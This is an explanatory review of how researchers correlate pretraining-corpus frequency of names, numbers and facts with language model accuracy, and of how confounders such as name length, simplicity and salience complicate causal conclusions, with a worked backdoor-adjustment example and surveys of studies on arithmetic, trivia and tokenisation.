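# Confounding in correlations between pretraining-corpus frequency and language model behaviour

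## How corpus counts are compared with model behaviour, and when a correlation shows a cause

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes, for each *token* (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Most of a model's abilities come from *pretraining*, in which developers run the model over a very large collection of text, the *corpus*, and repeatedly adjust its internal weights to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. They periodically save a copy of the weights, called a *checkpoint*.

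Some names, numbers and facts occur millions of times in a pretraining corpus, and others only twice. Models tend to do better on the frequent ones, and research groups have measured this for arithmetic, trivia questions and other tasks. This may be because models learn from repetition, but frequent items also tend to have shorter names and simpler facts about them, and they belong to topics that people write about at length. If any of these differences makes an item easier for a model, performance will rise with frequency even where repetition itself has little effect. Statisticians call this *confounding*, and researchers disagree about how much of the correlation it accounts for.

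### From a list of questions to a curve

A study of this kind starts with test items. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, took theirs from a knowledge base, a database that stores facts as subject, relation and object (Paris, capital of, France). They turned each fact into a sentence with a gap at the end ("Paris is the capital of ...") and recorded which candidate word was ranked highest by BERT, an early language model that fills gaps instead of continuing a text. They then counted the sentences in BERT's training text, English Wikipedia and a collection of books, that contain both "Paris" and "France". This number is a *co-occurrence count*. A simpler measure is *term frequency*, the number of times a single word, name or number occurs.

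Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, compared how often terms appear in the training text with model accuracy on arithmetic and trivia questions. The arithmetic prompts had the form "What is 23 plus 8?", with the first number running from 0 to 99 and the second from 1 to 50. For each first number, they averaged the accuracy over all the second numbers and compared it with the number of times the first number occurs in the training text. For each trivia question, they counted the training sequences that contained all the main names in the question and its answer. They then binned the questions by count and plotted the average accuracy of each bin.

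The horizontal axis of such a plot is nearly always logarithmic because corpus counts vary so widely. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) tested 4,081 English phrases made of a verb and "up" on the model OLMo-3 7B. The rarest phrase had a count of 2, the median 43,608 and the most common 103,842,740. On an ordinary axis, almost all of them would be crowded together at the left edge. On a logarithmic axis, each step multiplies the count by ten. A straight rising line then means that every tenfold increase goes with the same gain in accuracy, whether from 10 mentions to 100 or from a million to ten million. A finding that "frequency matters" therefore usually relates accuracy to proportional increases in the count.

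The outcome can be a change during training rather than accuracy at the end. *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) measured how far the model OLMo-7B-0724 moved towards the right answer between 83 billion and 2,457 billion training tokens. It counted short word sequences that end in each right answer and used the counts to predict the change. Low answer frequency was the strongest predictor, but it explained only about 2% of the variation that the other predictors left unexplained. The counts came from a sample of 25.7 billion tokens, roughly 1% of the text the model had been trained on by the later checkpoint. An answer that occurs fifty times in the full text is more likely than not to be missing from a 1% sample.

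### Why the training text has to be public

These comparisons require access to the text the model was trained on. Many developers publish a model's final weights but not its data; such a model is *open-weight*. A *fully open* release also includes the data and the intermediate checkpoints. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one from the Allen Institute for AI and names Marin, Apertus and K2-V2 as others. The release separates the data *pool*, about 9 trillion tokens of cleaned source text for pretraining, from the data *mix*, the tokens used to train the model. The mix can repeat parts of the pool, so a count in the pool may be wrong by whatever factor the developers chose for that source. Training also ran in stages: up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question answering, then long documents. A count that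 covers only the general text misses the later exposures.

The research group EleutherAI built the Pythia models for studies of this kind. The sixteen models have between 70 million and 12 billion parameters (the adjustable weights). Half were trained on the Pile, a public corpus of English text, and half on a version of it without near-duplicates. Each model has 154 public checkpoints, and all models in a set were trained on the same text in the same order, so a researcher can count exactly the text a model had been trained on by any checkpoint. The Pile contains 334 billion tokens under the Pythia tokenizer, but training stopped at 300 billion, so the standard models were not trained on part of the corpus. Biderman and colleagues therefore urge researchers to count in the reconstructed training batches rather than in the downloaded corpus.

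Researchers cannot get even rough corpus counts for many well-known models. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, point out that the developers of GPT-4 and PaLM-2 disclosed little about the sources, size or contents of their data. They also list models for which the public corpus only approximates the training data. RedPajama, for instance, is an outside attempt to reproduce the training data of Meta's LLaMA, so counts from it are only estimates of the counts in LLaMA's actual data. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues had the same problem with RoBERTa, so they trained their own RoBERTa on BERT's text.

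### Counting in trillions of tokens

The simplest method is to scan the whole corpus and count every match. This is slow with terabytes of text and thousands of test items, so most researchers build an index first. *What's In My Big Data?* uses an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word. The length of a word's list is its document count, and the number of documents that appear on two words' lists is their document-level co-occurrence count. A document count can differ from an occurrence count because one page may contain a name fifty times. Documents may also be repeated, as in the Pile, where more than 60% are duplicates, mostly because its makers deliberately included some sources several times.

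A *suffix array* is the usual tool for counting exact phrases of any length. It sorts every stretch of text that runs from some word to the end into alphabetical order, so the stretches that begin with the same phrase are next to each other. The text "Paris is in France and Lyon is in France" has nine such stretches, one for each starting word, and the two that begin with "is in France" are neighbours. A phrase's count is the number of stretches that begin with it. A computer finds the first and last of these by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about forty steps even with a trillion starting points.

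Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built such arrays for the Pile and three other corpora, 5 trillion tokens in all. Their system counts a phrase in under 20 milliseconds on average. The index takes up seven bytes per token, and building it for one corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens took about two days. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, used a compressed index less than half the size of the text itself. They indexed 46 terabytes of text this way, but queries are slower. Khan (2026), in *Cascade*, moved the sorting to a graphics processor, indexed the Pile in 37 minutes on one server and got the same counts as Infini-gram.

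It is now easy to count how often a string appears in a pretraining corpus, though the count can include unintended matches. For example, a count of "Paris" meant for the French capital also includes mentions of the town in Texas. Interpreting the counts is harder.

### What a causal claim adds

Confounding does no harm when someone only wants to predict which facts a model is likely to get right. The raw curve is enough for that, and Biderman and colleagues suggest using it this way. But a developer deciding whether to add more text about a subject to the next corpus needs to know how changing the count would affect the model. Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, give a medical parallel: yellow fingertips may predict gum disease well, since smokers tend to have both, but bleaching the fingers would not treat the disease.

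Bashir and colleagues define a cause accordingly, as something that changes an outcome when somebody perturbs it. Apply this to one fact, that Ouagadougou is the capital of Burkina Faso. Train a model on a corpus that states it 10,000 times, and the model will either get the question right or not. Train the same model on a corpus that is identical except that it states the fact ten times, and again there is a result. These are the two *potential outcomes* for that fact. In practice there is one corpus and one model, so researchers observe one of the two and have to estimate the other from different facts. The average difference between the potential outcomes, over a stated population of facts, is the *average treatment effect*, or ATE:

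$$\text{ATE} = E[Y \mid do(X=1)] - E[Y \mid do(X=0)]$$

Here $Y$ is the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), $X$ is the treatment (1 for common, 0 for rare) and $E$ is an average. The symbol *do* means that somebody sets the count rather than just observing it. With language models, this can be done literally by editing the corpus and training again, which is called a *retraining experiment*. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues call this highly impractical for large corpora and models, so they and others try to estimate the same quantity from an *observational study*, which uses an existing corpus and model without changing either.

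"Make the fact common" is still imprecise. A developer could paste the same sentence into the corpus a thousand times, write a thousand different sentences, or add a thousand articles that mention the fact in passing. These interventions may have different effects. Bashir and colleagues make the same point about smoking, where "do not smoke" and "smoke half as much" define different causal questions. The exact quantity a study aims to estimate is its *estimand*, and two studies of "the effect of frequency" can disagree just because their estimands differ. Every added sentence about Ouagadougou also raises the count of "Burkina Faso", so it may change the model's answers about other facts. That would violate an assumption in the textbook definition of the average treatment effect (ATE), which is that treating one case does not affect the others.

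### Drawing the assumptions

Researchers set out their causal assumptions as a graph, with a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. Leaving out an arrow means assuming that one variable has no direct influence on the other. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues drew a graph that runs from subjects, relations and objects, through co-occurrence counts and sentences, to the corpus, then to the model and finally to its prediction. They argued over successive versions until they agreed on this one.

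The length of a name is a plausible *confounder* in such a graph. It has an arrow to the count, because writers use short names more often, and another to the outcome, because a model has fewer chances to make an error in a one-token name than in a six-token name. These arrows connect count and accuracy through a *backdoor path*, a route that doesn't involve repetition.

A *mediator* is a variable through which a cause produces its effect. Suppose that facts with more mentions also appear in more varied wordings, and that this variety is what lets a model recognise a fact in a new question. Frequency then affects the model's behaviour partly through variety of wording. A researcher who compares only facts with equally varied wordings removes that part of the effect and so underestimates the total effect of frequency.

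But variety of wording could also be a sign of *salience*, a thing's prominence in the world, which leads people to write about it both often and in many ways. On that graph, the researcher should adjust for variety of wording. The researcher cannot tell from the counts alone which of the two graphs is right, because quite different causal mechanisms can produce exactly the same statistical relation between two variables, as Cho (2024) shows in *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning*. Choosing a graph therefore requires knowledge from outside the data.

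Once there is a graph, adjustment is simple in principle. Compare common and rare items within each level of the confounder, then average the results, giving each level the weight it has in the whole population. This is the *backdoor formula*:

$$P(Y \mid do(X)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X, z)\,P(z)$$

The sum runs over the values $z$ of the confounder.

### An invented example

In an example with invented figures, half of 2,000 facts are common in the corpus and half are rare. Facts with short, simple answers are easy, and the rest are hard. The common facts are mostly easy and the rare ones mostly hard.

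| | Easy facts | Accuracy | Hard facts | Accuracy | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 800 | 80% | 200 | 30% | 70% |
| Rare | 200 | 75% | 800 | 25% | 35% |

The raw gap is 35 points, and a plot of accuracy against count would look dramatic. Within the easy facts, however, common beats rare by only 5 points, and within the hard facts by 5 as well. To apply the formula, note that 1,000 of the 2,000 facts are easy, so each level gets a weight of one half:

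- if all facts were common: 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%
- if all facts were rare: 0.5 × 75% + 0.5 × 25% = 50%

The adjusted gap is 5 points. The other 30 points of the raw gap arise because easy facts are unevenly split between the common and rare groups. Easy facts have a weight of 0.8 in the raw figure for common facts, because 800 of the 1,000 common facts are easy, but only 0.2 in the raw figure for rare facts. The formula replaces both weights with 0.5. This change in weights is the only difference between $P(Y \mid X)$, what one finds among common facts, and $P(Y \mid do(X))$, what one would find after making facts common.

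The 5 points are the true effect only if easiness is the sole confounder. The general form of this assumption is *ignorability*, which means that the researcher has measured every variable that influences both treatment and outcome. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues describe it as "strong and untestable", and the example shows why. If nobody had recorded which facts were easy, the researchers would have reported 35 points and seen nothing wrong in their data. The 5-point estimate could be wrong in the same way if another confounder went unrecorded.

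The formula also needs both common and rare facts at every level of the confounder, a condition that Cho and others call *positivity*. If the corpus had no easy facts that were rare, the sum would be missing its 75%. This is a concern with real corpora, since it may be hard to find a world-famous person whom the corpus hardly mentions.

The choice of test items can also introduce bias. Suppose the makers of a test want questions that a model has some chance of answering, so they keep only facts that are common or easy. This leaves all 1,000 common facts and the 200 easy rare ones. The model still answers 70% of the questions about common facts correctly, but it now gets 75% right for the remaining rare facts, so frequency seems to reduce accuracy. Membership in the test is a *collider*, a variable that two others affect, here frequency and easiness. According to *Causal inference and effect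 estimation using observational data*, an analyst can bias a result by failing to adjust for a confounder or by adjusting for a collider. Restricting the study to selected items counts as adjusting. In *Collider scope*, Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017) argue that selection can distort associations and that medical researchers often assume it leaves them more or less intact.

With more than one or two confounders, or with confounders that vary by degree, researchers usually replace the table with a regression, which estimates the contribution of each variable while holding the others fixed. The study of verb phrases with "up" did this for frequency and predictability, which correlated at 0.34 in the OLMo-3 items. It checked this overlap and found it small enough for the regression to separate the two variables' effects. The check covers only the variables in the regression. An omitted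 variable that affected both frequency and the outcome could distort the coefficients without changing the result of the check.

Confounding can also hide an effect. For example, if common names were more ambiguous than rare ones, and ambiguity made questions harder, the added difficulty could cancel the benefit of repetition and leave a flat curve of accuracy against frequency. The slope of the curve, whether flat or steep, therefore doesn't prove how large the effect of frequency is.

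Researchers draw three conclusions from correlations between corpus frequency and model behaviour. Some think models get common things right because they trained on them more often. Others think frequency is mostly a proxy for length, simplicity, salience and topic, and that the curve of accuracy against frequency would flatten if these were held equal. And some argue that the right observational design can distinguish these two explanations without training a new model.

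## The view that frequency itself shapes what models get right

The case for frequency starts from how pretraining works. Each time a fact appears in the corpus, training adjusts the weights slightly in its favour. Training on other text may well undo ten such adjustments, but is less likely to undo ten thousand. If models learn facts this way, that is enough to explain the correlation between counts and accuracy. The two studies that first made this case in detail appeared in 2022 and used models that are now out of date, but later studies have found the same pattern in newer ones.

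### Arithmetic with common and rare numbers

A person who knows how to multiply can work out 23 × 18 about as well as 24 × 18. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Numerical Reasoning*, reasoned that a model that has learned to multiply should likewise be about as accurate with rare numbers as with common ones. They tested the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and two smaller EleutherAI models, all trained on the Pile. Most prompts gave two to sixteen solved examples before a new problem. Averaged over many multiplications, GPT-J was more than 20 percentage points more accurate when one factor was 24 than when it was 23. Both numbers occur in the Pile on the order of ten million times, but 24 occurs more often.

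To describe a whole task with one number, Razeghi and colleagues ranked its terms by corpus count and computed a *performance gap*:

$$\Delta = \text{Acc}(\text{most frequent 10\%}) - \text{Acc}(\text{least frequent 10\%})$$

With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 25.5% of the multiplications right. Ranking the problems by the count of one factor gave an accuracy gap of 69 points between the top and bottom tenths. The gap was 84 points when ranking by how often the two factors occur close together, and 87 for one factor together with the correct answer. A gap of 84 points requires at least 84% accuracy in the top tenth, so GPT-J did very well on some multiplications and very poorly on others, and the counts largely predicted which. It got 81% of the additions right, with gaps of 29 to 45 points.

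Converting units of time also gave large gaps, up to 88.5 points for minutes into seconds. The exception was decades into years, which only requires adding a zero. With eight examples, GPT-J got 99.6% of these right and the gap was zero. Accuracy that high leaves little room for a gap, whether from repetition or from some numbers being harder than others, so this result can't show whether frequency stops mattering once a model has mastered a rule.

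GPT-J might have memorised the common products. Razeghi and colleagues had no direct way to identify memorised products, so they removed the combinations of two factors and a product on which accuracy was above 85%, as those most likely to have been memorised. Accuracy on the remaining problems still depended strongly on the counts. The 85% cutoff would, however, keep a product that the model had memorised imperfectly and drop one that it had computed. The check therefore shows that the correlation doesn't rest entirely on the best-answered problems, but it can't show how much of the remaining correlation is due to memorisation.

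Razeghi and colleagues state that they make no causal claim and that confounders may remain. Their operands ran only from 0 to 99, so when they ranked by the frequency of a single factor, each tenth contained about ten numbers. Those numbers may differ in more than frequency, as 24 and 23 do.

### Counting the documents that could answer a question

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, studied the same question with trivia. They ran an *entity linker*, a program that identifies which person, place or thing a name refers to, over 2.1 terabytes of pretraining text. For each test question, they counted the documents that mention both the main entity in the question and the main entity in the answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

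They called these the *relevant documents*, but in a hand-checked sample of 300, 33% contained enough information to answer the question, another 27% contained something useful, and the other 40% or so contained nothing useful. If the share of useless documents were the same for every question, it would only shift the curve sideways on a logarithmic axis. It would distort the slope if the share of passing mentions differed between common and rare entities.

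The largest model tested, the 176-billion-parameter version of the multilingual model BLOOM, answered 25% of questions correctly at around 10 relevant documents and over 55% at around 10,000, a gain of roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in relevant documents. All the other models showed the same trend, at different levels of accuracy. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM was over four times as accurate as the smallest.

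Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy also rose with the count of the question entity alone or the answer entity alone. But among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, neither count predicted accuracy. They concluded that single-entity counts predicted accuracy only because a common entity tends to appear alongside more things.

Kandpal and colleagues then considered whether questions about rare things are simply harder. In Natural Questions, one of their two question sets, some questions had answers from five people, so they could score each person against the other four. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, whereas the models did worst on those. Kandpal and colleagues took this as evidence against the difficulty explanation, but the people had a Wikipedia page in front of them and the models were answering from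 memory. When the models were given the paragraph that contained the answer, their accuracy also fell as the document count rose. So questions about rare things are, if anything, easier to answer from a page. But an answer that is easy to find on a page can still be hard to memorise, for example because it is a long and unfamiliar name, and the human comparison doesn't test for that.

### Removing the documents and training again

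Because this evidence was correlational, Kandpal and colleagues also changed the training data. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a 305-gigabyte corpus of English web pages. They grouped trivia questions by how many relevant documents each had (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), drew 100 questions from each group and deleted every document relevant to any of them, which removed about 30% of C4. They then trained a second model on the rest.

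Both models did badly on questions that originally had few relevant documents, and the difference between them was small. On questions that originally had many, the second model did much worse than the first. Because both models answered the same questions, the names, the answers and their real-world prominence cannot explain the drop. This makes the result the strongest evidence in either of the two early studies.

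In Kandpal and colleagues' deletion experiment, each model made a single pass through its corpus, so the model trained after the deletions took 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse in general. They tried to account for this by looking only at questions whose documents they had deleted, but shorter training affects those questions too. Also scoring both models on questions with similar document counts but no deleted documents would have shown how much of the drop came from shorter training and the loss of so much other text.

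The run also estimates something narrower than the effect of frequency in general. It removed all the relevant documents that the entity linker found, so it estimates the difference in accuracy between the original count and a count of roughly zero. It doesn't estimate the slope in between, which a developer choosing between 100 and 1,000 documents about a subject would want to know. Accuracy dropped more in bins with higher original counts, but this doesn't establish the slope, because deletion may bring every bin down to about the same low accuracy. In that case, the drop in each bin is the original accuracy minus a constant, and it rises with the count for whatever reason the original accuracy did. The same pattern would appear if common facts were also easier to learn.

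Kandpal and colleagues found that, on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of model size. Extrapolating from this trend, they estimated that a model would need more than 10<sup>18</sup> parameters to match human accuracy. They therefore thought it more promising to let models look up documents. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, report that scaling has since improved average performance but that failures on rarely mentioned knowledge persist.

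### Frequency and the way a model stores a relation

A model might get common facts right and still store them in the same way as rare ones. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for a difference inside the model. A model represents a name such as "Miles Davis" as a long list of numbers, a *vector*. Earlier research had found that for some relations, such as the one between musicians and their instruments, a single formula approximately turns the vector for any subject into the vector for its object:

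$$o \approx W s + b$$

Here $s$ and $o$ are the vectors for the subject and object, and $W$ and $b$ are a matrix and a vector that stay the same for the whole relation. Merullo and colleagues estimated $W$ and $b$ from eight examples per relation, for 25 relations in GPT-J and in two sizes of OLMo, the Allen Institute's open model. For OLMo, they used eight checkpoints and counted how often each subject and object had appeared together in the training sequences up to each checkpoint.

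Their main measure of how well the formula works is called *causality*. For example, they use the formula to work out how to edit the vector for Miles Davis so that the model should answer "guitar" instead of "trumpet", then make the edit and check whether the answer changes. The score is the proportion of such edits that succeed. It measures how edits inside the model affect its output, not whether the corpus caused the model to store the relation this way. The evidence on that question is a correlation like Kandpal's.

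The editing score correlated strongly with the average co-occurrence count of a relation's subjects and objects (0.82), and less strongly with the subject's count (0.66) and the object's count (0.59). The mean score exceeded 0.9 when the average co-occurrence count was above 1,097 in GPT-J, 1,998 in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo and 4,447 in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo. The OLMo thresholds held at early checkpoints as well as late ones, so a relation that had passed the threshold after 41 billion tokens was very likely to have a high score by then. Bigger models may need fewer co-occurrences, but three models trained on two corpora are too few to establish this.

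However, a model can recall a fact correctly after fewer than a thousand mentions. The larger OLMo named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, though each star and its constellation co-occurred only about 21 times on average. Its editing score for that relation was 44%. The thresholds therefore describe when a relation takes on a uniform linear form, which tends to accompany accuracy but is not the same thing. They are also averages over whole relations. The 25 relations differ in many ways besides frequency, such as the number of possible answers, and measuring them at eight checkpoints does not increase the number of relations.

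### The same facts in twelve languages

In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on 1,197 facts in twelve languages over the course of its training. For each language, they counted the documents that contain both the subject's and the object's names in that language. The same fact can be common in English and nearly absent in Korean. This gives variation in the frequency of a single fact, which a study in one language lacks.

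The correlation between the logarithm of the count and the probability of a correct answer was weak after 20 billion and 41 billion training tokens. It reached 0.95 by 125 billion tokens and was 0.93 at 1.7 trillion. English accuracy levelled off at about 80% by 209 billion tokens. Liu and colleagues concluded that frequency largely explains which facts the model recalls.

Those correlations are so high partly because they describe averages. Each answer is either right or wrong, so a probability of being right has to be calculated over a group of facts with similar counts, which removes the scatter among individual facts. Liu and colleagues also tried to predict individual answers. For each language, they chose the count that best separated right answers from wrong ones and predicted success for every fact at or above it. They described the resulting accuracy as much better than random guessing.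 A tougher comparison is to ignore the counts and always predict the more common outcome in that language. The following figures come from their published breakdown, which leaves out facts whose names are identical in two of the languages.

| Language | Facts | Always predicting the commoner outcome | Predicting from the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 914 | 81.7% | 82.2% |
| Arabic | 1,197 | 82.5% | 82.5% |
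| Russian | 1,084 | 69.0% | 70.2% |
| French | 943 | 60.4% | 62.4% |
| Spanish | 933 | 53.3% | 58.5% |

In English, the count improves the prediction for only four of 914 facts. Spanish shows the largest improvement of the twelve languages, at about five points. These results are consistent with the correlation of 0.93, because a group average can follow frequency closely while individual facts vary widely around it. Even with a correlation that high, the count doesn't determine whether the model knows a particular fact.

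Many of the misses were right answers to questions about rare facts. In Arabic, 209 of the 210 right answers were for facts below the cut-off. Liu and colleagues attribute such cases mainly to transfer from English. They found these cases mostly in relations with few possible answers, such as a country's continent, where lucky guesses are also more likely. If transfer is the explanation, the Arabic count measures only part of the model's exposure to the fact, because English documents also influence the Arabic answer. Liu and colleagues leave testing the causes by changing the corpus to future work.

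### Which parts of the argument a common cause could also explain

Supporters of this view can point to a correlation between corpus frequency and accuracy that recurs across tasks, models and corpora. Accuracy rises steadily with frequency, and the correlation is stronger for pairs of terms than for single terms and appears early in training. Chance is unlikely to explain all of this, but an unmeasured common cause, such as a fact's salience or simplicity, could explain much of it.

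Take replication. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked 8,913 references against bibliographic databases. In the 16 models on which they based their main analysis, they fitted the quality of the references with

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma)$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters, $S$ is the amount of literature on the topic and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. Size and topic together explained 60% of the variance. Smith and colleagues suggest a mechanism: a model stores more facts than it has room to keep apart, so the facts interfere with one another, and repetition strengthens a fact's signal while a larger model has less interference. But $S$ is the number of works in OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly literature, and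 not a count from any model's training text. It measures how much researchers have written about a topic. A topic with millions of papers also offers millions of possible right answers, and one with fewer than fifty offers few.

Kandpal and colleagues compared document counts for the same trivia questions in five corpora that different groups had collected in different ways. The rank correlations were between 0.87 and 0.97, so a question with many relevant documents in one corpus usually has many in the others. Finding the same relationship between document count and accuracy with a new model and a new corpus therefore makes a fluke less likely, but it does not remove the confounding, because much the same facts are prominent in each corpus.

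*Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) tested exposure directly against prominence, using OLMo corpus counts and Wikipedia measures of popularity. The two measures correlated strongly, but the models' judgments of which entities are popular followed the corpus counts more closely, including for obscure entities. This favours frequency, but Wikipedia popularity is an imperfect measure of salience, particularly for obscure entities, and a count over a huge corpus may measure salience better. Judging how popular something is also differs from getting a fact about it right.

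Accuracy should rise steadily with the count if repetition helps models learn, but it would also do so if it depended on a confounder that rises steadily with the count. In the smoking example, people with yellower fingertips would probably have worse gums, because heavier smokers have more of both problems.

In the studies by Kandpal and by Merullo, the count of a pair predicted accuracy better than the count of a name. If short names were the whole explanation, the two counts should have predicted it about equally well. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in Pythia-12B for entities with several names. Accuracy rose with both the count of the name used in the question and the count of the entity under all its names, and the entity count was the stronger predictor. These results count against confounders that belong to a single name,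 but do little against those that belong to the fact. For example, Florence is central to Dante's life, so writers often mention the two together, and the same centrality may make the link easier to learn from each mention. Kandpal's test on pairs with fewer than five documents is also hard to interpret, because a very common entity that almost never appears with the answer is probably a famous thing in a question about an obscure detail, and that obscurity could cancel any benefit of the fame.

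Early appearance also fits both explanations, since a model would learn simple facts early even if repetition made little difference. Simplicity could also account for the OLMo thresholds, even though a relation's count grows during training and its simplicity does not. If the training text is well mixed, a relation's count at any point is roughly its rate of occurrence multiplied by the amount of training so far. Suppose the editing score actually depended on simplicity multiplied by the amount of training, and simpler relations occurred at higher rates. The two products would then rise together, and a threshold in the second would look like a threshold in the count.

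The direction of a model's errors gives supporters a better argument. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, gave models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. They tested what best predicted a model's answer: which name was more frequent in the corpus, which came first in the question, or which was correct. At the earliest public checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2, frequency was the best predictor in 15 of 18 versions of the task. These included eight of the nine that asked for the smaller item, where the more frequent name is usually wrong. The difficulty of the questions can explain why a model makes mistakes, but not why the mistakes favour the more frequent name.

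Name length could still explain the preference for frequent country names, if models preferred short names and short names were more common. Chan and colleagues also trained small models on text in which the countries appeared about equally often, and the early preference for frequent names became much weaker, even though the names were the same length. They had to select different passages to even out the counts, so the topics of the text changed along with the frequencies. In the larger models, the preference faded as training went on.

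## The view that frequency stands in for length, simplicity, salience and topic

On the rival view, models do learn from repetition, but common items also differ from rare ones in at least four other ways: they tend to have shorter names, be simpler, be more prominent in the world and belong to better-covered topics. Each difference could raise accuracy even with frequency held fixed, and together they might account for much of the slope of accuracy against frequency. The objection is strongest for differences that exist before anyone collects a corpus, because adding text can't change them, and weaker for differences that frequency itself produces.

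### Short names and short answers

Frequent words are shorter than rare ones, which linguists call Zipf's law of abbreviation. *Frequency, Informativity and Word Length* reports that researchers found this pattern in all 986 languages they tested, from 80 families. Petrini, Casas-i-Muñoz and colleagues (2023) found in *Direct and indirect evidence of compression of word lengths* that frequent words also take less time to say, across 46 languages.

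People seem to shorten expressions they use often. In experiments with artificial languages, learners chose shorter forms for more frequent meanings when they had to be both accurate and quick. Length is still a confounder, because how often people talk about a thing influences both the length of its name and its count in a corpus. Adding a thousand documents about Ouagadougou to a corpus would raise the name's count without changing its length.

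Length can affect a model's score through the scoring rule alone. In many multiple-choice tests, the evaluator computes the probability of each answer text given the question and takes the highest as the model's choice. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, write this score as

$$\ell(a) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \log P(a_j \mid x, a_1, \ldots, a_{j-1})$$

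where $x$ is the question and $a_1, \ldots, a_m$ are the tokens of answer $a$. No term can be above zero, so each extra token lowers the total. Suppose a one-token answer has probability 0.3, and a three-token answer has probability 0.6 at every token. The products are 0.3 and 0.216, and the short answer wins. If the common answers are also the short ones, this rule favours them when they are right and penalises rare answers when those are right. Both effects make the curve of accuracy against frequency steeper.

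An evaluator can correct for this by dividing the score by the answer's length. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes dividing by the number of tokens or by the number of bytes (roughly, characters). Only the byte count is independent of how the model splits text into tokens. Another correction subtracts $\log P(a)$, the answer's log-probability without the question, which leaves a measure of how much the question raises the answer's probability. But answers that are common in the corpus tend to be probable even without the question, so this correction also removes part of frequency's effect. That is fine when studying whether the model has learned the fact, but not when studying whether it prefers familiar answers.

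Scoring choices can change conclusions. Qian and colleagues scored six Norwegian models under two setups that differed in length correction and several other settings, and one ranking was largely the reverse of the other. A curve relating corpus frequency to model behaviour might be just as sensitive to how the models are scored.

The alternative is to compare items of equal length. *What Improves During Pretraining?* did this for temporal variability, its term for how much the probability of a question and its right answer varies across eight models, each trained on web text from a different year. Longer items were less variable, with a rank correlation of −0.16. The study sorted each benchmark's items into ten bins by length, split every bin into low-, medium- and high-variability thirds, and pooled the thirds across bins. This reduced the correlation with length to 0.006. The same procedure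 would work for corpus counts, except that it holds length in tokens constant, and a name's frequency helps determine how many tokens it has.

### How frequency shortens a name in tokens

A *tokeniser* splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Byte-pair encoding, a common method, builds this vocabulary by starting with single characters and repeatedly joining the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces. A frequent name therefore ends up as one token, while a rare name stays in several pieces.

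Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, tested whether being a single token raises a word's probability. Words in the vocabulary are more frequent than words outside it, so a direct comparison would mix the effect of being a token with the effect of frequency. To avoid this, they used a *regression discontinuity* design. Byte-pair encoding adds candidates in ranked order until the vocabulary reaches a size that the developer chose, say 32,000. Candidates just before and just after this cutoff have similar features, including frequency, but only those before it become tokens. A jump in probability at the cutoff therefore estimates the effect of being a token.

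Being a token multiplied a string's probability by about 2.7 in models with 850 million parameters, and by as much as 17 in the small models. The estimate applies to strings near the cutoff and concerns their average probability across contexts, so it doesn't measure how many more facts a model gets right. It does show that frequency affects behaviour through the tokeniser. A researcher who compares only names with equal numbers of tokens excludes this effect and so underestimates the total effect of frequency.

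Whether adjusting for token length is a mistake depends on which text determined the vocabulary. For *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained twelve small models on English Wikipedia but reused an existing tokeniser. Adding Wikipedia articles about a town would not change how that tokeniser splits the town's name, so token length is a pre-existing difference that the researcher should adjust for. Token length becomes a mediator when the developer also rebuilds the vocabulary from the changed corpus. Length in characters is a confounder in both cases.

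### Round numbers and easy sums

Small numbers are the most common in ordinary text. In the British National Corpus, a collection of spoken and written English, the number 1 makes up 18.1% of all whole numbers and the number 2 another 10.8%, according to *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*. Pajot, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2025), in *The compositional nature of number concepts*, counted the number words from 1 to 99 in books in six languages. Frequency fell roughly as $1/n^2$, with peaks at numbers divisible by 10, 5, 3 or 2, but not by 7. Adjusting for word length barely changed these results, so the link between simplicity and frequency is not just an effect of length.

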